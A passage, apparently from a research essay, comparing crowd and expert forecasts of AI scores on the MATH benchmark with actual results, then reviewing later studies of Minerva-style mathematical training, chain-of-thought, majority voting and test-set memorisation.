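The Metaculus forecasts were slightly too high for 2023 and too low for 2024 and 2025. In log-odds, the median forecasts implied gains of 1.03 in the first year, 0.54 in the second and 0.41 in the third. The actual gains were 0.82, 1.50 and at least 1.26. The forecasters expected progress to level off, as it had on many older benchmarks, and some may have thought that errors in the answer key would limit scores. But the number of right answers per wrong answer rose from 2.3 in 2023 to about 10 in 2024 and at least 36 in 2025.

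Forecasters corrected much of this error as time passed. In early August 2023, when the record was still 69.6%, the Metaculus median forecast for June 2024 was 88.9%, 2.2 points below the result. The crowd's forecasts were close both times when made less than a year ahead.

A crowd forecast made just before a question closes shows much less about forecasting skill. Barnett's question about the record at the start of 2025 drew 76 forecasters, and its page shows a crowd forecast of 95% and a result of 94.8%. But the result matches the score OpenAI published for its o1 model in September 2024, so forecasters only had to look it up by the time the question closed.

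OpenAI tested o1, and DeepSeek tested R1, on MATH-500, the subset of 500 problems that OpenAI had set aside for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It takes less compute to run than the full test, but small differences in scores mean little. DeepSeek listed 97.3% for R1 and 96.4% for a later version of o1. That gap of 0.9 points is four or five problems, which is less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on each score. MATH therefore stopped distinguishing the leading models around the turn of 2025, less than four years after its release.

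People lost interest in the exact record at about the same time. The Metaculus question that had opened just after Minerva's release stopped taking forecasts on 29 June 2025, with 60 forecasters. It was scheduled to resolve on 29 August but was still unresolved in October.

Smaller models had improved even more. In 2024 a version of Qwen2.5-Math, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 75.8% with 1.5 billion parameters, using one answer per problem and no code. The GPT-2 model that held the record in 2021 had the same number of parameters and scored 6.9%. Some of the rise may come from test problems in the training text, since MATH had been public for three years by then. But those problems would have to account for a very large part of the rise for the 2021 estimate, that a score of 40% would take 10³⁵ parameters, to be right.

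Lists of MATH scores from these years mix different kinds of test. One widely copied list has GPT-4 at 42.5% with one answer, 69.7% when it could run code, and 84.3% when it ran code, checked its work and chose among several answers by vote. The list also gives Minerva 62B a score of 64.9% for 2022, well above the larger model's 50.3%. But the 64.9% counts a problem as solved if the right answer was among the model's five most common ones, which is a much easier test. Using the top entry for each year would therefore overstate both the 2022 record and how far the forecasters missed.

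### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together a much larger group of forecasters. Its 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. They forecast the record MATH score for 2024 and 2030, first in about July 2022 and again in about October.

In the first stage, shortly before or after Minerva scored 50.3%, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt concluded that they hadn't known about Minerva, perhaps because some ran out of time, and that their intuitions about mathematics were poorly calibrated. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts, but they may simply have heard about Minerva's result sooner.

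By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their 95th percentile a long way, to somewhere above 88.9%. This bound follows from Steinhardt's comparison with Metaculus, whose forecasters in August 2023 had a median of 88.9% and gave about a 25% chance to a record above the superforecasters' 95th percentile. One forecaster in the tournament cited Minerva's 50.3% and the 12.7% predicted in Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

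The AI experts ended with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2024 had nearly the same median, 80.7%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. He thought practice in calibration accounted for the difference, since most new forecasters make their intervals too narrow.

In September 2025 the tournament's organisers scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had been settled. The AI benchmarks included QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the AI results as follows.

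| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The summary calls these the probabilities that each group assigned to "the achieved outcomes", without defining the term for a test score. The probability of any exact score is tiny, so the figures most likely mean the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. The experts' forecast fits this reading, since a bell curve with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95% leaves 21.4% of the probability above a score of about 87%. The same curve would give a score of 94.8% or more only a 5% chance, so the institute must have used a lower result for 2024. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 87.9%, which it reached that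 year by running code, would fit well.

If this reading is right, the table tests calibration. A well-calibrated group's percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and so average about 50%. Four independent percentages would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters' did, about 0.1% of the time, and 24.6% or less, as the experts' did, about 4% of the time. But the four outcomes were not independent, and neither were those for MATH and MMLU in 2022. If the four had been perfectly correlated, these chances would be about 10% and 25%. The evidence of poor calibration is thus moderate to strong for the superforecasters and weaker for the experts.

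The same forecasters expected too much from some other technologies, so the underestimates don't reflect a general habit of expecting too little. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

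Over all the settled questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, though, predicting no change would have been further off than the experts' forecasts were. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so the misses on AI benchmarks don't show whose views about the distant future to trust.

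### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

With MATH nearly solved, forecasters turned to harder tests. For a survey run by the newsletter AI Digest, 421 people predicted the records on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their medians with the results. Four of the benchmarks report a percentage:

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier record | Median forecast | Result | Difference in log-odds |
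|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | extremely hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| Cybench | cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |

A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine-learning research tasks on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Every miss in the table is much smaller than the crowd's miss of 1.94 on MATH in 2022, and one forecast was too high rather than too low.

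FrontierMath is the closest successor to MATH here. Its record score rose from 2% to 40.7%, and the median forecast was almost exactly right. But this forecast was easier than the 2021 one, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, and many respondents knew this. They had to predict a further rise of 0.78 in log-odds over a year, while the 2021 crowd had to predict a rise of 2.61 in less time.

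Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench partly because many expected AI companies to withhold high scores for fear of scrutiny. Some also called the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores. The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified came partly from expecting companies to train their models specifically for that benchmark and scores near the middle of the scale to rise quickly.

These forecasters were a different group from those of 2021. They came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, although a group with such expectations should be less likely to underestimate AI.

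Few forecasts for 2026 have been scored so far. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) chose ten tasks in five areas, five that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. The easier mathematics task was to solve the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the harder one was to write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference. In July, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad. By 13 August, AI had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, though readers disagreed over whether it could have written the papers by itself. Planned Obsolescence judged that mathematics was well ahead of the forecast and that milestones in general were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

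The tally of tasks gives that conclusion only limited support. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to complete about five of the ten by the end of December, and about three by mid-August if progress were even. AI had clearly completed two, the Olympiad problem and a Pokémon game, and probably a third, a simple visual novel. The research paper was arguable, and AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding. The author, who scored the forecasts with help from two AI models, points out that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated progress comes from the mathematics and from a separate forecast of how long a software task AI could complete, which already looked too low by early March.

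## 2022 to 2026: later tests of data, written reasoning and voting

Because Google never released Minerva, outsiders couldn't vary its training data, written reasoning and voting one at a time. From 2023 on, other groups ran such tests on open models. Their results suggest that web pages contributed more to Minerva's score than scientific papers did, that mathematical training would have added far fewer points without written steps, and that 64 solutions per problem were enough for most of the benefit of voting.

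### The recipe on other models

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, came closest to repeating Minerva's whole method. They started from Code Llama, a version of the open model Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of code, and continued its pretraining on a public collection of 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers, 15 billion of OpenWebMath and 11 billion of mathematical code. As in Minerva's training, 5% of the mixture was more general material. They used Minerva's four solved examples as the prompt and checked answers with SymPy.

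| Base model | Extra training | Before | After | Gain in log-odds | After, vote over 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 200B tokens | 4.5% | 18.0% | 1.54 | 33.5% |
| Code Llama 34B | 50B tokens | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.88 | 43.1% |

Llemma 7B outscored Minerva 8B on MATH, both with a single answer per problem and with voting. With voting, Llemma 34B came within 0.3 points of Minerva 62B. So Minerva's method didn't depend on PaLM or on anything else Google kept private.

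The larger Llemma model gained less in log-odds than the smaller one, as the larger Minerva models had. Like them, it had started from a higher score and received less of the new training. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed the second difference by training three sizes of Llama on the same 200 billion tokens, nearly three quarters of which were mathematical web text. Developers now call this stage mid-training because it comes between general pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

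| Base model | Before | After 200B tokens | Gain in log-odds | Best score after 20B more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.3% | 18.3% | 1.59 | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2% | 24.9% | 1.30 | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 37.0% | 0.77 | 44.8% |

The largest model gained half as much as the smallest, even though all three had the same amount of training. A model that is already better at mathematics seems to improve less, which probably explains part of why the larger Minerva models had smaller gains. The comparison is imperfect because the group adjusted the larger models' parameters in smaller steps and the 8B model came from a different Llama release.

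The last column has no counterpart in Minerva. For those 20 billion tokens, the group added large sets of solved problems, some of which other researchers had derived from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues also found that a few-shot score can fail to show the full effect of training on mathematical text. They trained a 3B Llama on each of two collections of mathematical web pages, and the two models had fairly similar scores at first. After reinforcement learning, one had improved a great deal, while the other had improved only slightly and often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Training on 100 billion tokens of mathematical text also gave about the same score as training on 70 billion, but the scores differed after reinforcement learning. These results matter for developers choosing training text today, but they don't change the interpretation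 of Minerva's 2022 score, because Minerva had no reinforcement learning stage.

### Web pages and scientific papers

Nearly half of Minerva's training mixture was arXiv papers, but the Minerva group did not test them separately from the web pages. At DeepSeek, the Chinese company that later developed R1, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of data in *DeepSeekMath*. They trained each copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter general language model on a different collection for 150 billion tokens, repeating the smaller collections as needed. They then tested each copy with a few-shot prompt and had it write out its steps.

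| Training text | Size of collection | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | | 3.0% |
| MathPile, over 85% arXiv papers | 8.9B tokens | 3.3% |
| arXiv papers only | 28.0B tokens | 3.4% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6B tokens | 8.9% |
| Llemma's collection | 51.9B tokens | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek's own collection of web pages | 120.2B tokens | 13.6% |

The gains from the two arXiv collections are within sampling error. The group repeated the test with a 7B model that had already trained on code, using 40 billion tokens from each collection in separate runs. The model's score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with MathPile and to 11.1% with arXiv papers alone.

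If arXiv papers did as little for Minerva, the 540B model's 24.8-point gain came from about 12 billion tokens of web pages. The model had not trained on all of Google's web text, so in that case Google could have scored higher with the same amount of training by replacing some of the papers with more of that text.

The experiment does not show whether arXiv papers helped Minerva. Shao and colleagues warn that they did not test arXiv papers in combination with other text or in larger models. Minerva mixed papers and web pages in equal parts, and its largest version was 77 times the size of their 7B model. A research paper might be too difficult for a 1.3B model to learn much from but useful to a 540B model. DeepSeek also kept arXiv papers as 10% of the mixture for its final model.

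The table contains some evidence that including arXiv papers in a training mixture does no harm. ArXiv text made up two sevenths of the training for the model that used Llemma's collection, and that model scored 2.3 points higher than the one trained on OpenWebMath alone. But the difference might be due to the collection's mathematical code or to repetition in the other run, which went through OpenWebMath about eleven times.

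Azerbayev and colleagues tried several mixtures in short training runs and measured perplexity on the MATH training problems. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. It was slightly lower with twice as much web text as arXiv text (1.478) than with the proportions reversed (1.487). Minerva's gain therefore probably came mostly from web pages, though nobody has measured what the arXiv papers added in a model of its size.

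The OpenWebMath result also suggests that forum text can improve a model's score, although Math StackExchange text had not helped GPT-2 in a small 2021 experiment. OpenWebMath consists largely of the same kind of text, and training on it almost tripled the score of a model slightly smaller than the GPT-2 that held the first record.

DeepSeek's final 7B model, before any fine-tuning, scored 36.2% with one answer per problem, compared with 33.6% for Minerva 540B. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the DeepSeek model's extra training on 500 billion tokens took about a quarter as much computation as Minerva 540B's on 26 billion. DeepSeek made this possible by collecting text from a public archive through repeated searches with a simple text classifier. That method did not require 2024 technology, so a smaller model might have reached Minerva's single-answer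 score in 2022 if someone had collected enough suitable text.

Shao and colleagues also concluded that models benefit from training on code before mathematics. The evidence from MATH is weak, because the 1.3B model scored 15.3% when code came first and 14.4% when general text came first, a gap that sampling error could explain.

### Direct answers and written steps

Lewkowycz and colleagues did not test Minerva on MATH without written steps, so the value of those steps has to be estimated from other models. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between direct answers and answers with written steps, known as chain-of-thought. Written steps raised scores on mathematical tasks by an average of 12.3 points. That average covers tasks from grade-school arithmetic to advanced mathematics, so it is too broad to apply to Minerva.

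The group's own tests are more useful, because they gave 14 models the MATH problems under both conditions. The average gain was 27.6 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | 12.4% | 6.3 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17.4% | 32.7% | 15.3 | 0.84 |
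| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 47.2% | 33.4 | 1.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.4% | 62.1% | 22.7 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.3% | 69.6% | 45.3 | 1.96 |

Writing out steps barely improved the weakest model's score, as one would expect from 2022 research on chain-of-thought. The gain varied widely among the stronger models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than GPT-4o mini with written steps, but much higher when both models answered directly.

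Comparing PaLM and Minerva with models that had similar scores gives a rough estimate of the missing figures:

1. PaLM 540B scored 8.8% with written steps, which is between Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Subtracting those models' gains in log-odds leaves about 4% to 8% for direct answers. The 175B GPT-3, which did answer directly, scored 5.2%.
2. Minerva 540B scored 33.6% with one answer, close to Claude 3 Haiku. The next three models up, including Llama 3.1 8B, gained between 1.21 and 1.72 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.84 to 1.72 leaves about 8% to 18%.
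3. Without written steps, mathematical training would therefore have raised the score from 4–8% to 8–18%. That is a gain of at most 14 points, compared with the 24.8 points that the Minerva group measured.

By this estimate, written steps added at most 5 points to PaLM's score but between 16 and 25 to Minerva's. Training and written steps each increased the gain from the other.

The main weakness of the estimate is that developers now train models heavily on step-by-step solutions after pretraining. Minerva had only the four solved examples in its prompt and any worked solutions in the web pages it was trained on. The largest gains in the table probably reflect training that no model had in 2022, so Minerva's score with direct answers is more likely to be near the upper end of the estimated range than the lower end.

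Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, to see where chain-of-thought helped. It helped mainly with carrying out the calculations and algebra, but using a program for these steps worked even better.

The Llemma results fit this finding. Mathematical training raised Code Llama 7B's score by 13.5 points when it worked in words, but by only 4.3 points (from 17.2% to 21.5%) when it could run Python code. Much of what the model learned from mathematical text seems to have been how to carry out steps reliably, which Python could already do for it. The gain with Python may also have been smaller because Code Llama was already good at writing programs and had less to learn.

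### How voting levels off

An appendix by Lewkowycz and colleagues explains why majority voting soon stops improving. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a problem with probability p₁ and its second most common with probability p₂. In k solutions, each answer's share of the votes varies by about two standard errors either way. The two ranges stop overlapping, at the latest, when

k = 4/(p₁ − p₂)².

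Establishing a lead of 25 percentage points takes at most 64 solutions, and a lead of 10 points takes at most 400. On most problems the leading answer is clear early, and further votes don't change it. By the same reasoning, an answer's probability must be at least about 6% to be reliably distinguished from zero with 64 solutions. Pass@k keeps rising with more attempts because a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, even by luck.

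*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between generating a right answer and selecting it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 10,000 solutions to each of 128 randomly chosen MATH problems. As the number of solutions per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best method for choosing an answer without knowing the solution went from 40.5% to 41.4% correct, or about one more problem.

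Luck can account for much of a high pass@k. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt but 57% within 10,000 attempts.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit on voting the modal ceiling. With unlimited votes, a model's score equals the share of problems on which its most common answer is right. They find that a vote nears this limit within a few dozen solutions, as Minerva's did. The argument depends only on how votes are counted, so it applies equally to 2022 models and current ones.

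They also describe a limit on how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's accuracy. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n attempts contain as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, 64 attempts are worth 8.8 independent ones and 256 are worth 9.7. Running a model many times on the 500 problems of MATH-500 therefore can't fully replace testing it on all 5,000.

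*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of voting depends heavily on whether a model's wrong responses give the same answer. In an example with 12 wrong responses, the expected accuracy of voting is 20.5% if all 12 agree and 97.8% if they all differ. A model's accuracy with one answer is therefore not enough to predict its accuracy with voting.

As in the marble problem, a shared mistake can make extra votes lower a score. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) examines problems with only two possible answers, and shows that models with the same 75% score on one vote can respond very differently to more votes. If a model solves every problem 75% of the time, voting raises its score towards 100%. A model that always solves seven problems in twelve, and solves the other five only 40% of the time, also scores 75% with one vote, but voting lowers its score towards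 58%. The risk is smaller on MATH, where wrong answers can differ from one another, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

Researchers have seen such declines in practice. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as they collected more votes. In tests of small models, *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) finds that voting sometimes replaces a right answer the model gave in a single run. The best rule for when to vote skipped voting on 59% to 100% of questions with Qwen models and on 10% to 58% with Gemma models. Voting may also have replaced some of Minerva's right answers on MATH, but the net gain of 16.7 points shows that it helped on many more problems.

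More varied solutions don't solve the problem. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that variety helps when a reliable judge picks the best solution, since one good attempt is enough. In a vote, variety helps only if it makes the right answer more common than any other answer.

A trained verifier could do better than voting if it recognised correct answers that are in the minority. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 69.6% with voting and just under 80% with OpenAI's verifier, but Brown and colleagues found that the scoring models they tried levelled off much as voting did. OpenAI had published a verifier for GSM8K in 2021, so Google could have trained one for Minerva. These later results don't show whether a verifier built on a weaker model would have beaten voting on MATH.

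Gains from voting in later models are also a poor guide to Minerva. Voting more than doubled the odds of a right answer for both Llemma models, a slightly larger effect than it had on Minerva. After reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's 7B model scored 51.7% without voting and 60.9% with 64 votes, a gain of 0.37 in log-odds, or about half of Minerva's. Shao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had raised the model's voting scores but not its pass@k. After such training, the model more often gives right answers that it could already find. Voting partly does the same thing, so it has less to add.

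### Memorised and altered problems

Some later models had clearly seen the MATH test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% of them despite the missing text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could reproduce any of the problems in a set newer than both models.

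This memorisation had misled researchers about training methods. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH scores even when it rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues got the same result on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards improved scores steadily. They concluded that the random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve what it had memorised.

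A model that memorised a problem might still have been able to solve it without doing so. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest MATH problems, which 12 doctoral students rewrote in two ways. The simple versions need the same method as the original but have a different answer. The hard versions look almost the same as the original but need a different and more difficult method.

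| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple changes lowered most scores a little, but almost all of the average drop came from problems in the training part of MATH, which developers are free to use. Average accuracy across all 18 models fell from 55.9% to 51.7% on those problems, but only from 51.2% to 51.1% on problems from the test part. Even a fine-tuned version of the Qwen model that had memorised so much fell only from 58.3% to 53.9% on the test problems, and with 115 problems that drop could be chance. Models that knew the original problems could evidently also solve close variants of them.

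The drops on the hard versions are harder to interpret, because those problems would be more difficult for anyone. Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong solutions. One original problem chooses three of ten people at a round table at random and asks for the probability that they sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three also present in order, and each must sit next to the previous presenter. The second presenter must therefore sit between the other two, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the new condition and answered 1/12. From 20 errors per model, the group estimated that this kind of mistake caused 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude's. Models with high MATH scores thus have real skill with familiar types of problem, but they also tend to treat unfamiliar problems as familiar ones.

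None of this is direct evidence about Minerva. Google collected Minerva's web pages in January 2022, ten months after MATH became public, while the Qwen model came out in 2024 and trained on far more text. The best indirect evidence comes from Llemma, whose web text resembled Minerva's and can be inspected. Azerbayev and colleagues searched it for runs of 30 words or symbols from the MATH test and found matches for 348 problems, about 7%, but for only 34 of the official solutions. They read 100 of the matches between a problem and a web page. In 50, the page had a solution with the right answer, and in the rest it had no solution, or a wrong or missing answer.

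Llemma 34B did no better on problems that had a match in its training data. At level 5, it solved 6.1% of the problems with a match and 6.4% of those without one. The other levels showed no consistent pattern either, although level 1 had only 11 matches.

If Minerva's web pages overlapped with the test to the same extent, about seven in a random 100 problems would have a match. The Minerva group checked 100 problems and found none, but these were the ones on which the model's votes agreed most. They were probably easy, while about three quarters of Llemma's matches were at levels 4 and 5. The check could therefore have missed an overlap of this size, but such an overlap would be too small to explain the record. If Minerva had solved all 7% of problems with a match from memory, its score without credit for those answers would still have been about 43%, more than three times the forecast.
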